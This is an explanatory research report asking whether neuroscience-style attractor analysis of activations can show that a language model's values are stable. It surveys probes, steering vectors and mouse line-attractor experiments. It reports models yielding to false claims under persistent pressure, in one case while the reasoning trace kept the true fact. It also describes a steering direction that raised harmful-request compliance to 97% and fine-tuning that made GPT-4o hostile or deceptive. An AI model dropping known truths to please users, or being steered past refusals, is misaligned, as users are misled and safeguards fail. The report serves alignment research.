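# Can attractor analysis of activations show whether a model's values are stable?

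## The claim being tested and the terms it needs

An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, toward which a system moves from every nearby starting point. Neuroscientists use the idea to explain how a circuit of brain cells can hold a memory or a decision even though each cell alone soon loses its input. They test the explanation by looking for patterns of activity that persist, comparing the paths that lead into them, and disturbing the circuit to see whether it returns to them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, also compute with changing patterns of numbers, and researchers have begun to use the neuroscientists' methods on them. These methods might settle whether a model's values are stable, for example whether a model that favours honesty in one conversation will keep favouring it.

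Honesty under pressure shows why this question is hard to answer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a user who never gives up a false belief, and let it argue with the model under test for up to 25 turns. In one run, the user believed that traffic lights sense waiting cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro began by correctly saying that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically. It still held firmly to that answer at turn nine, but at turn twelve it asserted that the sensors work by weight. Like many current models, it writes out a reasoning trace before it answers. In the trace for turn twelve, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to include a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.

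Four commercial models went through the same treatment on 100 questions with a false premise. Within five turns they had failed on 25% to 51% of the questions, and within 25 turns on 65% to 97%. These rates include two to eight questions per model on which the model lacked the right answer from the start. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the four, judged all the replies, which may have biased its own result. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 88% of the turns that the annotator checked. A five-turn test would have shown GPT-5.6 Terra to be honest on three questions in four, but after 25 turns the figure was about one in three. In 76 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 92 failures, the reasoning trace still contained the correct fact. Whether a model has a stable value when it keeps the fact in its reasoning but fails in its reply depends on what "stable" means.

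### Three claims under one name

The weakest claim is consistency across contexts, meaning that the same value shows in unrelated conversations. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, gave 21 models a psychological questionnaire on ten values after short chats about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess. They measured ipsative stability, a term from psychology for the correlation between the order of one individual's values on two occasions. With no assigned character, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct scored 0.84 and LLaMa-2-70b scored 0.17.

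In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between pairs of outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed the same across tasks, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier reported coherent value systems that remained stable when questions were translated or reworded. The two results don't really conflict, because rewording a question doesn't change the task. But anyone who claims that a model's values are consistent has to specify how fine-grained those values are, because a model may rank lives above money in every task while the rate at which it trades one for the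 other changes.

Persistence is a different claim, that a value lasts through one long context. *SPINE* tests it in conversations with an opponent. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tests it without one. It prompted two models to express either strong benevolence or its strong opposite, then had them answer 100 questions in a single conversation. Both settings faded toward neutral, so the prompted value clearly did not persist. This could mean that a more neutral underlying disposition is durable, or only that an instruction has less influence as the text after it grows. The fading alone does not show which explanation is right.

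The third claim is return after a disturbance. Here the best evidence so far concerns facts, not values. In the experiments of Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, a simulated user pressed a wrong answer on a model and then withdrew the pressure. The measure of what remained was

Δ = p_after(w) − p_clean(w),

the probability of the wrong answer w after the attempted recovery, minus its probability in a fresh conversation. The subtraction matters because some wrong answers are tempting without any pressure. Seven models on two sets of questions gave 14 combinations. A retraction by the user, a stronger reset instruction or a request to self-verify restored the clean behaviour in only two or three of them. Deleting the pressure from the history restored it in all 14. That perfect score is weak evidence of return, though, since a model without the history is close to starting afresh.

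*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) comes closer to the design a neuroscientist would want. Every recovery test branches from the same saved conversation, at the point where the model has just adopted a false answer. Some branches remove or replace parts of the history. Others keep it and add up to ten neutral exchanges before asking the question again, which is the closest equivalent to disturbing a circuit, then leaving it alone and waiting.

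### What a transformer does with a token

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the other tokens in the context, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

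Layers do not replace the vector. Each one adds its output to it, and the running vector for a token is its residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. If h(l) is the vector on entering layer l, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)),

where f_l stands for everything layer l computes. An activation, in what follows, is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token, so each h(l) is an activation.

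The formula looks like Euler's method, which follows a differential equation in small steps by adding to each position a step that depends on that position. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) gives this similarity as the reason for treating a model's layers as a path through space. However, the notation omits that f_l also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, because of attention, so one token's h(l) does not by itself determine its h(l+1).

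Probes and value directions connect activations to values. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) trained one on texts labeled with ten basic human values. The probe computes s = Wh + b, where h is an activation, W and b contain numbers fitted in training, and s holds ten scores, one per value. Each score is a value reading. Each row of W is a direction in activation space, and a value direction is one whose reading is meant to track a value or preference.

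Steering runs the other way and changes the activation in order to change what the model does:

h′ = h + αa.

Liscio and colleagues defined a as the average activation for texts that express one value minus the average for texts that express its opposite; α sets the strength and sign of the steering. The effects of steering, whether by this method or by prompts, often faded or reversed over ten turns of conversation.

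Some papers use "stable" to describe a probe rather than the model it measures. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) calls a value space stable if the boundary between "harmful" and "harmless" activations stays roughly where it was as contexts change. This is useful for measurement, but a model could still cross a stable boundary in every second conversation. Probes can also be unstable. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues fitted a direction that separated ethical from unethical answers. Its readings swapped sides after a few exchanges in which the user declared an "opposite day".

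### States, attractors and basins

The remaining terms come from mathematics, and Khona and Fiete (2021) explain them for neuroscience in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*. A dynamical system is a set of variables and the rules that determine how they change. The state is the values of the variables at one moment, and a trajectory is a sequence of states over time. When change happens in steps, the rule is a function F applied repeatedly, x(t+1) = F(x(t)). The iterated process is whatever a given analysis applies repeatedly. A fixed point is a state x* with F(x*) = x*.

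The state of a ball rolling in a bowl is its position and velocity. Wherever the ball starts inside the bowl, friction slows it until it rests at the bottom, which is a fixed point. A ball balanced exactly on the rim is also at a fixed point, but the lightest touch sends it away. Only the bottom is an attractor, which Khona and Fiete define as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. Without the word "minimal", the whole bowl could be called an attractor because balls stay in it. The inside of the bowl is the attractor's basin, the set of starting states that end at the attractor. If there are several bowls side by side, the starting state determines which bottom the ball reaches.

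The attractor a system settles into can be a single point, a repeating loop, or chaotic motion that never repeats but stays within bounds. Noise doesn't eliminate attractors. If someone keeps shaking a bowl, a ball inside it jitters near the bottom and may occasionally jump out.

Of the three claims about values, return is the closest to this definition. Persistence is weaker evidence of an attractor, because if the bottom of the bowl were flat, the ball would still stay wherever it stopped, but a push would move it permanently. Consistency is weaker still, because balls found in the same spot may have been put there. The evidence in *Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) has this limit. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases of a long document describing an AI agent's identity and found that their activations, averaged over all tokens, were closer to one another than to those of documents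 describing other agents. Texts with the same content should cluster this way with or without an attractor. Despite the title, Vasilenko makes only the geometric claim that the activations cluster, and leaves open whether anything pulls them together.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) proposes the bolder hypothesis that personas correspond to stable regions, or basins of attraction, in a low-dimensional space inside the model. It defines a persona as a stable profile of dispositions, including values, that can be recognised again. If the hypothesis is right, some values would be stable in the full sense. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives reason to doubt that such a basin is deep. It finds the default assistant persona's position "somewhat fragile", because deliberate prompts can dislodge it and some ordinary conversations make it drift.

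### Layers, tokens and turns

Looking for an attractor in a language model requires choosing an iterated process to study. There are three candidates, and a result for one does not carry over to the others.

Within a single run of the model, the steps are the layers. The state is the residual stream at a given layer, for the token of interest and, strictly, for the earlier tokens that attention can reach. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call this the vertical trajectory in *Chaos in reason*. Each layer has its own weights, the numbers fixed in training, so the rule changes at every step. The process also stops after a few dozen steps, which leaves little time for the state to settle. The report later covers whether this process, or either of the others, can have fixed points at all.

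During generation, each step is one token, and the model applies the same weights at every step. Jaca and colleagues use "horizontal trajectory" for the path of the newest token's activation at one fixed layer. Researchers usually record that activation, but it is not the whole state. The next token depends on the whole context, which the model stores as attention vectors that it can recompute from the text. Two runs could therefore pass through the same activation and diverge at the next token. Random sampling also adds noise.

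In a conversation, each step is a turn, made up of a user's message and the model's response, and the state is the transcript so far. A human user influences the state from outside, so researchers often let models talk to each other instead. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate for 20 turns on each of 20 topics. They used a separate program to turn each response into 384 numbers, which place it as a point in a space, and found that each model's conversations ended in their own region of that space, which they call an "attractor-like basin". The result therefore concerns what the models wrote, not their activations.

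*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) states that an agentic loop's real state is text, that the numbers are derived from it afterwards, and that nobody can verify the conditions classical stability theorems assume. For much the same reason, *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) treats claims about basins as more fragile for LLM loops than for systems whose rule of change is known directly.

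Training is a fourth, much slower process, in which each step changes the weights. Khona and Fiete make the same distinction for brains, treating connection strengths as constant over seconds but variable over longer periods. Training can change a model's values. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which training on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o give hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions. The methods discussed in the rest of this report all treat the weights as fixed, so they don't address whether values survive further training.

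A search for fixed points would have to find states that one of these processes leaves unchanged and that nearby states move toward. An alignment of trajectories would have to find the same pattern of motion in different contexts, beyond what similar prompts alone would produce. A perturbation experiment would have to show that activations return after a push while the context stays intact. All three methods would then have to connect the state they found to a measurement of the model's values that is relevant to its behavior.

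## What neuroscientists require before calling a state an attractor

*How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (Simons Foundation, 2019) reports that an input to a single neuron usually affects its output for only about 20 milliseconds, yet the neurons that represent a plan can stay active for several seconds while an animal holds the plan in mind. In an attractor model, neurons that excite each other keep each other active after the input ends. But long-lasting activity has other possible causes. For example, a slow signal from elsewhere in the brain could drive the neurons the whole time, and a recording of those neurons alone would look much the same. Khona and Fiete list criteria for telling these cases apart.

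### Points, lines and rings

How a circuit should respond to a perturbation depends on the shape of its attractor. A point attractor is a single state that activity returns to after a small push, like a ball settling back to the bottom of a bowl. A circuit with several point attractors can store a choice between separate options.

A line attractor is a continuous line of steady states. It works like a level gutter with a ball in it. The sides roll the ball back to the bottom, but it stays wherever it is put along the gutter's length. The attractor is the whole line, since no single point on it draws the ball away from the others. A neural circuit with a line attractor can store an amount. One example in Khona and Fiete is the circuit that holds the eyes still. Each horizontal gaze angle has its own level of activity, and a brief command moves the activity to a new level, where it stays even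 in the dark, when the animal cannot see whether its eyes have slipped.

A ring attractor is a line attractor whose ends meet. Mammals have one that represents head direction. When the animal turns a full circle, the activity returns to where it started.

Lines need precise tuning. Write r for the activities of the neurons and W for the strengths of the connections between them. Left alone, the activity decays, while feedback through the connections adds to it. In suitable units of time,

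dr/dt = −r + Wr.

Along the line, the feedback Wr equals r, so it cancels the decay and the activity stays constant. In other directions, the feedback is too weak to cancel the decay, and the activity shrinks. If the feedback along the line is also slightly too weak, the stored amount slowly decays.

A circuit with a line attractor corrects noise that pushes its state off the line, but not noise that moves the state along it, because the state can rest equally well at any point on the line. Random noise in each of N neurons pushes the state in N directions, and only about √(K/N) of a random push lies along an attractor with K dimensions. A line or a ring has one dimension, so in a circuit of 10,000 neurons that fraction is one hundredth. These uncorrected errors accumulate. After a time T, the variance of the position has grown in proportion to KT/N, so the typical error doubles when the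 time quadruples.

Khona and Fiete cite recordings from monkeys that had to remember one of several locations on a circle. During the wait, activity in the prefrontal cortex drifted at random along a one-dimensional path, its variance grew steadily with time, and the drift predicted the monkeys' mistakes. Activity at a point attractor does not drift like this, because it returns to the same point after a small push in any direction.

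The difference matters for values that come in degrees. If a language model represented its degree of caution along something like a line attractor, most random pushes would barely change how cautious it was. But small pushes toward less caution could add up over a long conversation, and a test that used one random push would miss that effect.

### The five criteria

The mammalian head-direction circuit is the clearest example of what Khona and Fiete require. Their first criterion is confinement, meaning that the circuit should stay at or near a much smaller set of states than its neurons could in principle produce. Several thousand neurons could fire in an enormous number of combinations, but recordings from the head-direction circuit show only those that form a single ring.

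Neuroscientists also require that the state return quickly to that small set after a disturbance. In the head-direction circuit, activity sometimes leaves the ring spontaneously, and researchers have observed it flowing back.

Invariance is the stricter requirement that the same set of states should persist over time, across conditions and kinds of behaviour, and without tuned input. Tuned input favours some of the attractor's states over others, as a visible landmark does when it shows the animal which way it is facing. Constant input that favours no state is allowed, because no part of a brain runs in complete isolation. Sleep is a good test because a sleeping animal has no changing heading to track. The ring was present during both waking and REM sleep.

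The set of states and the relationships between cells must stay the same, but the current state and what it represents may change. For example, a new landmark can change which heading each state represents, and the circuit still meets this requirement as long as cells that fired together before continue to fire together.

Isometry applies only to integrators, which are circuits that add up an input over time. The head-direction circuit is one, because it tracks heading by adding up turns. Isometry requires that equal changes in the outside quantity move the state equal distances along the attractor. A ten-degree turn, for example, should move the state the same distance around the ring whichever way the animal was facing.

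The last criterion is anatomical evidence that the neurons are connected in the way attractor models predict. In flies, the head-direction neurons form a physical ring, and a bump of activity moves around it as the fly turns. Khona and Fiete treat such evidence as highly supportive but neither necessary nor sufficient. Scrambling the neurons' positions while keeping every connection would destroy the visible ring but leave the attractor mathematically unchanged.

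### Why confinement and return are not enough

Khona and Fiete hold that confinement and return are necessary but not sufficient for calling a state an attractor, because a circuit with no attractor can show both.

An experiment can itself confine neural activity. When monkeys repeat the same few arm movements, activity in their motor cortex follows stable, low-dimensional paths. The activity may be this simple only because the experimenters asked for so few movements, and nobody knows whether it would stay as simple if the monkeys made every movement they can. Perturbation experiments also provide evidence that input from the thalamus, a structure deeper in the brain, drives these paths during skilled movements.

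Even rich and varied input does not settle the matter. Suppose an upstream area has activity u with thousands of dimensions, and its connections P to a target area pass on only two of them. The target's activity is then

r = Pu.

r stays on a two-dimensional surface however much u varies, so the target area shows confinement. If r is pushed off the surface, a fresh copy of Pu soon arrives and overwrites the push, and an observer sees a rapid return. But the target area has no tendency to restore anything, and the target's pattern would vanish if the upstream area fell silent. This arrangement, in which signals pass forward and never loop back, is called a feedforward projection.

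Invariance is decisive because states that the circuit itself generates should survive when the input changes or disappears, while states that the input imposes should change with it. Two kinds of cell that rodents use for navigation give different results on this test. Place cells fire at particular locations, and grid cells fire at regularly spaced points across the floor. In any one room, the activity of either population stays on a low-dimensional surface, so a study in one room might have concluded that both have an attractor. When the animal moves to another room, pairs of grid cells from the same group keep their relationship to each other, but pairs of place cells do not. The same difference appears over a long night's sleep. Khona and Fiete count grid cells among the established attractors and leave the question open for place cells, which may get much of their pattern from their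 inputs.

Another test of where an attractor sits is to push a circuit from one permitted state to another. If the circuit generates the attractor, or feeds into the circuit that does, it should stay in the new state after the push ends. If it only reads out an attractor from elsewhere, it should revert when its next input arrives. So a circuit with its own line attractor should return to its original state after a push off the line, but stay in its new state after a push along it. This is a more demanding prediction than that the circuit returns after a push.

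The feedforward objection also applies to transformers, whose activations pass through the layers only once per run. Khona and Fiete note that a few feedforward steps are enough to correct errors. So if a perturbation experiment on a transformer finds that a pushed activation recovers by the last layer, the recovery is weak evidence of an attractor.

### A line attractor for aggression

Research on the hypothalamus offers a closer precedent for a value than research on gaze or head direction. This region deep in the brain regulates innate behaviour such as fighting and mating. Stimulating one population of its neurons makes a male mouse attack, but few of those neurons fire specifically during attacks. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) looked for a pattern in the population as a whole.

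They used a recurrent switching linear dynamical system, a statistical model that describes complicated motion as a series of simple regimes. It has two main equations:

x(t) = A_z x(t−1) + b_z + noise

y(t) = C x(t) + d + noise.

Here y(t) is the recorded activity of all the neurons, and x(t) is a short list of hidden numbers that summarise it. The matrix A_z and the constants b_z determine how x changes from one step to the next while the circuit is in regime z, and the regime can switch as x changes. The matrix C gives how strongly each neuron contributes to each hidden dimension, and d is a constant.

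The eigenvalues of A_z show how long activity lasts. An eigenvalue λ is the factor by which activity in one particular direction shrinks at each step, and it gives a time constant

τ = 1 / |log |λ||.

With λ = 0.5, activity fades in a step or two, while with λ = 0.99 it takes about 100 steps to fall to roughly a third of its starting value. A system has an approximate line attractor when one direction has a far longer time constant than the others, so that a push in that direction lasts long after pushes in other directions have faded.

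In six male mice, Nair and colleagues found one dimension of neural activity with a time constant of over 100 seconds. On a normalised scale, activity along it averaged 0.30 while a mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 while it mounted the intruder to assert dominance, and 0.82 while it attacked. Across 14 animals, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77). When a second intruder replaced the first, the activity jumped away from this line attractor, then returned to nearly the same point on it. The same analysis found no line attractor in a neighbouring region involved in mating, so the method does not always produce one.

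This evidence was still correlational. A slowly building signal from another brain region, or from the intruder's smell, could have produced the same fitted line. Nair and colleagues acknowledged that a definitive test would require perturbing the neurons.

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) carried out that test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. The microscope they needed works only on a mouse whose head is fixed in place. Such a mouse cannot fight, so they had it watch other mice fight instead. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor were the same for watching as for fighting.

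The researchers fitted a model with two hidden dimensions to recordings from nine head-fixed mice and found a slow dimension, x₁, and a fast one, x₂, nearly at right angles to each other. Choosing two dimensions built some confinement into the result, so they used the model only if it explained at least 70% of the variance in data left out of the fitting. For each dimension, they then picked five neurons that had large weights on it and responded reliably to light. They removed the fighting mice and, with the observing mouse in complete darkness, used a laser to make the five neurons fire for two seconds at a time, with 20 seconds between pulses.

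Stimulating the x₁ neurons pushed activity along the line of states that the circuit normally visits (an on-manifold perturbation). In eight mice, the effects of successive pulses added up. Activity decayed slowly after each pulse but did not return to where it had started. The effects stopped adding up after the third pulse, which suggests that the line has an end. Stimulating the x₂ neurons pushed activity off the line (an off-manifold perturbation). In seven mice, activity along x₂ rose during each pulse and decayed to baseline before the next.

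Vinograd and colleagues combined two perturbations to distinguish a line attractor from a single point attractor. They first moved the state along the line by stimulating x₁ neurons, then pushed it off the line by stimulating x₂ neurons. The state returned to its new position on the line, whereas a circuit with a single point attractor would have returned to the original baseline. To rule out a general effect of laser stimulation, they also stimulated randomly selected neurons that carried weight in neither dimension, and activity along both dimensions stayed flat.

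The perturbation ruled out explanations that the earlier correlations had left open. The other mice were gone, so mounting excitement from watching a fight could not explain why activity outlasted the pulses. Activity also built up in x₁ neurons that the laser had not targeted, even those more than 50 micrometres from a target, so the persistence spread through the network. In eight mice, stronger coupling between x₁ neurons correlated with slower decay along the line (r² = 0.87). This is supporting anatomical evidence, though Vinograd and colleagues inferred the coupling from responses to stimulation and did not trace the connections. Their simulations could reproduce the timing only with chemical signals that last about 20 seconds, so slow chemical signalling probably produces some of the persistence that standard attractor models attribute to fast feedback.

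The biggest gap for anyone interested in values is that stimulating either set of neurons produced no obvious change in the head-fixed mouse's behaviour. The experiment showed that the circuit holds a state, but the evidence that this state determines a mouse's aggressiveness still comes mainly from correlations in the 2023 study. Someone who found a similar line in a language model would likewise need one experiment to show that the state persists and another to show that moving it changes the model's choices.

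A companion study, *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024), raises the question of how much invariance to demand. It found a line attractor in female mice that tracked their readiness to mate. The line passed several tests. When the researchers briefly inhibited the circuit in three mice, the state left the line and came back. When they made the male stop mating for one to five minutes, activity along the line stayed high. But when they followed four females through their hormonal cycle, the line appeared only on receptive days. On those days the longest time constant was typically more than three times the second longest, while on unreceptive days the two were almost equal. Removing the ovaries abolished the line, and hormone injections restored it.

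This circuit would fail a strict reading of the criterion of invariance across conditions. It seems more sensible to say that the attractor exists under one hormonal state and that hormones change too slowly to matter during a single encounter. A claim that a language model's values are stable would need similar limits, because they might be stable under one system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) but not under another.

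### A choice between two states

Experiments on the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, provide the link to behaviour that the hypothalamus experiment lacked. Hidehiko Inagaki, Karel Svoboda and their collaborators studied part of this area in mice. In the task that Khona and Fiete describe, a mouse receives a cue for one of two actions and has to wait about a second before acting. During the wait, activity moves toward one of two end states, one for each action. If an experimenter disturbs the activity then, either the circuit corrects the disturbance and the mouse acts as planned, or the activity jumps to the other end state and the mouse takes the wrong action.

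Both outcomes support the idea of two point attractors. A correction shows that the state had a basin, and a jump shows that a strong enough push moves it into the neighbouring basin instead of leaving it between the two. A test of a model's values should therefore record where the state goes when it does not return, and whether the model's choice also changes.

There is less evidence on invariance. The end states were similar when the cue came through a different sense, which Khona and Fiete count as a partial test. They also point out that the mice had trained for a long time on a task with two answers, so the two states probably reflect the training. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* supports this reading. When mice in that study had to choose when to lick, activity in the same area ramped up gradually, like an adjustable timer. Questions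 with two possible answers could mislead researchers studying a language model in the same way. The model's activations might fall into two groups because there are two answers to give, whatever the model values.

Removing tuned input is the hardest requirement to apply to a language model. An experimenter can switch off the lights while the circuit's own activity continues, but deleting an instruction such as "be honest" from a language model's context also deletes part of the state. A fairer equivalent may be to let the conversation move to subjects where nothing in the text favours the value, then check whether the same states reappear when a new choice involves that value. The table applies this and the other criteria to language models.

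| Criterion | What would count as meeting it in a language model |
|---|---|
| Confinement | Activations linked to the value stay near a small set of states, even though the prompts differ widely in topic, wording and number of possible answers |
| Return | After a brief push off that set, activations come back over later tokens or turns, with the context intact and no new reminder of the value |
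| Invariance | The same set of states appears across tasks, topics and conversation lengths, and without text that favours the value, within limits stated in advance |
| Isometry, for values held in degrees | Equal differences in how strongly the model acts on the value match equal distances between activations |
| Supporting anatomy | Identifiable components carry the state forward through stored context or generated text, which supports the case but cannot prove it |

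## How values are read from activations

In the animal experiments, researchers could watch the animal to check what a pattern of neural activity represented. With a language model, they have no such outward sign of what it values. Its activations might settle into a fixed point that represents the language of the conversation or the format of the answer, and the mathematics would look the same as if the fixed point represented a value. Attractor analysis therefore needs a method for reading values from activations that researchers have already tested against the model's behaviour.

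Researchers find value directions in two main ways. They compare activations on texts that express a value with activations on texts that don't, or they look for the direction that best predicts the model's choices. The first method shows how a model represents a value that appears in writing, and the second shows how it represents what it is inclined to pick. The two directions may differ, because a model can write a good essay in praise of tradition without preferring tradition.

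### Directions from contrasting texts

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, worked with ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, among them benevolence, security and power. They collected 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots and had a model answer them. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers, for each value, into those that expressed it and those that did not. For every answer, Han and colleagues averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens. The value direction is

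v = (mean activation of answers that express the value) − (mean activation of answers that do not).

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for benevolent answers and (1, 1) for the others. Then v = (2, 0). A reading along v depends only on the first number, because the second had the same average in both groups. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models in the study, an activation has 3,584 numbers.

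A common variant uses matched pairs of answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives it as

s = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)],

where x is a question, y⁺ is an answer that shows the behaviour, y⁻ is an answer that does not, a is the activation at the chosen layer and N is the number of pairs. Averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the averages. The advantage of pairs is that both groups contain the same questions, so whatever the questions contribute largely cancels out. The result is a good summary when the two groups form distinct clusters. When they overlap, the individual differences may point in many directions and the average may describe few of them.

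*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with comparing texts that differ in context as well as in value. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for texts that did and did not reflect the value "security". Of the 25 most frequent words in each group, only three appeared in both lists. The security texts often used the words "online", "digital" and "financial", so a direction fitted to them would partly represent computer security. They then had GPT-4o write a partner for each security text, with the same setting and sentence structure but behaviour that reflected the opposite value. The two lists now shared 17 words, and the words that still differed included "safe" and "peace" in the security texts and "unpredictability" in their partners.

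They trained a classifier, P(e) = sigmoid(w·e + b), to tell the activations e of the two groups apart, and took w divided by its length as the value direction. Any difference between the groups that helps separate them can affect the classifier, so matched texts are at least as important here as they are for subtraction. A security direction that tracked topic instead would give high readings throughout a long conversation about online banking, and an analyst could mistake the unchanging topic for a stable value.

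Instructions can contaminate a direction in a similar way. Han and colleagues built two directions for each value, one from answers the model gave with no system prompt (intrinsic expression) and one from answers it gave when the system prompt told it to hold the value (prompted expression). The two overlapped in every layer but were far from identical. To isolate what only the intrinsic direction contained, they removed its projection on the prompted one:

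v_int-only = v_int − [(v_int · v_pr) / (v_pr · v_pr)] v_pr.

Swapping the two vectors gives the prompted-only part. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was then steered with each vector while it filled in a values questionnaire with a six-point scale, in five languages. The full intrinsic direction raised the score for the target value by 1.74 points on average, and the full prompted direction raised it by 2.21. The intrinsic-only part raised it by just 0.47, but the prompted-only part raised it by 1.62.

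Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted direction for each of the ten values. The differences pointed in similar directions, which suggested that the prompted directions all contain a general tendency to do what the system prompt asks. They tested this on harmful requests, with system prompts that urged the model to comply. Adding the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the success rate of these attacks from 13.3% to 97.2% on one standard set of requests. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 27.0% to 89.0%.

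If a researcher builds a benevolence direction by telling a model to be benevolent, the direction captures both benevolence and obedience. If the reading along that direction stays high for 20 turns, the model may simply still be following its system prompt. Directions built from unprompted answers are safer for studying stability, although they steer the model less strongly.

Successful steering is a weak test of whether a direction represents a value. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) asked in *Steering Geometry* whether steering vectors represent values or exploit shortcuts that happen to produce the right answer. Schwartz's theory makes this testable because it arranges values in a circle, where neighbours such as benevolence and universalism support each other and opposite values conflict. With 20 values, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts that the directions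 for two values k steps apart have a similarity of cos(18° × k). That is 0.95 for neighbours, zero for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites.

Abootorabi and colleagues compared this prediction with vectors from seven steering methods. Four methods derive the vector from differences between activations, and the other three adjust it until the model gives the desired answers. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation with the theory was between 0.27 and 0.51 for the activation-difference methods. It was between 0.03 and 0.12 for the optimisation methods, and none of those correlations was statistically significant. Both groups steered the target value about equally well, but they affected the other 19 values differently. Activation-difference vectors tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones, while optimised vectors shifted related values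 much less predictably.

This is a good reason to prefer activation differences, but it doesn't show that the resulting directions represent the model's own values. The best correlation fell from 0.51 in the base model to 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version. A base model has learned mainly to continue text, including a lot of text in which people who praise benevolence also praise universalism. Its tidier circle probably represents knowledge of which values people tend to hold together. Finding out whether the model prefers any of those values would require examining its choices.

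### Directions from the model's own choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from choices. They assembled 6,000 tasks, including ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and repeatedly offered a model two tasks and let it pick which to complete. From the picks they estimated a utility μ for every task, a number for how much the model favours it. The estimate assumes that

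P(model picks A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Tasks with equal utilities each win half the time. A task with a lead of one wins 84% of the time, and a task with a lead of two wins 98%. The fitting procedure finds the utilities that make the observed picks most probable. An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, repeated the whole procedure three times on Gemma-3-27B and obtained utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. These preferences are therefore repeatable, at least when the situation stays the same.

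To build the probe, Gilg and colleagues gave the model each task alone and recorded the activation x at the end of the user's message, before the model replied. They fitted weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b came as close as possible to the task's utility. On tasks not used to fit the probe, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

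A probe can predict utilities accurately without reading any preference. If a model likes mathematics, for example, the probe can detect that a task is mathematical and predict a high utility. Gilg and colleagues therefore held out each topic in turn and trained the probes only on the rest. The correlations fell slightly, to 0.83 and 0.87. In the earlier report, a probe given only a summary of the task's text reached 0.35 on held-out topics, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma's activations. The final study used a much better text summary as its baseline, and both models' probes still outperformed it.

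A more convincing check keeps the task fixed and changes the preference. When Gilg and colleagues told the model in a prompt that it adored or hated cheese, its choices on cheese-related tasks shifted, and the probe's readings shifted with them (r ≈ 0.95). They also wrote pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, such as whether the character was fascinated by talks on AI or found them dull. They then measured how much each of 50 tasks rose in the probe's ranking from one version to the other. The task that matched the changed sentence rose most in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

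They then tried to control choices. At layer 23 of Gemma, they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task's tokens and subtracted it from those for the other's. As the strength went from −6% to +6% of the typical length of an activation, the probability that Gemma picked the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same length had no effect. The same method barely worked on Qwen, although the probe predicted utilities better on Qwen than on Gemma. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest swing in probability was 0.06 at a strength of 5%, and it never exceeded 0.17 at much greater strengths. So a direction can predict utilities accurately without giving much control over choices, at least with the methods they tried.

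#### One direction for opposed preferences

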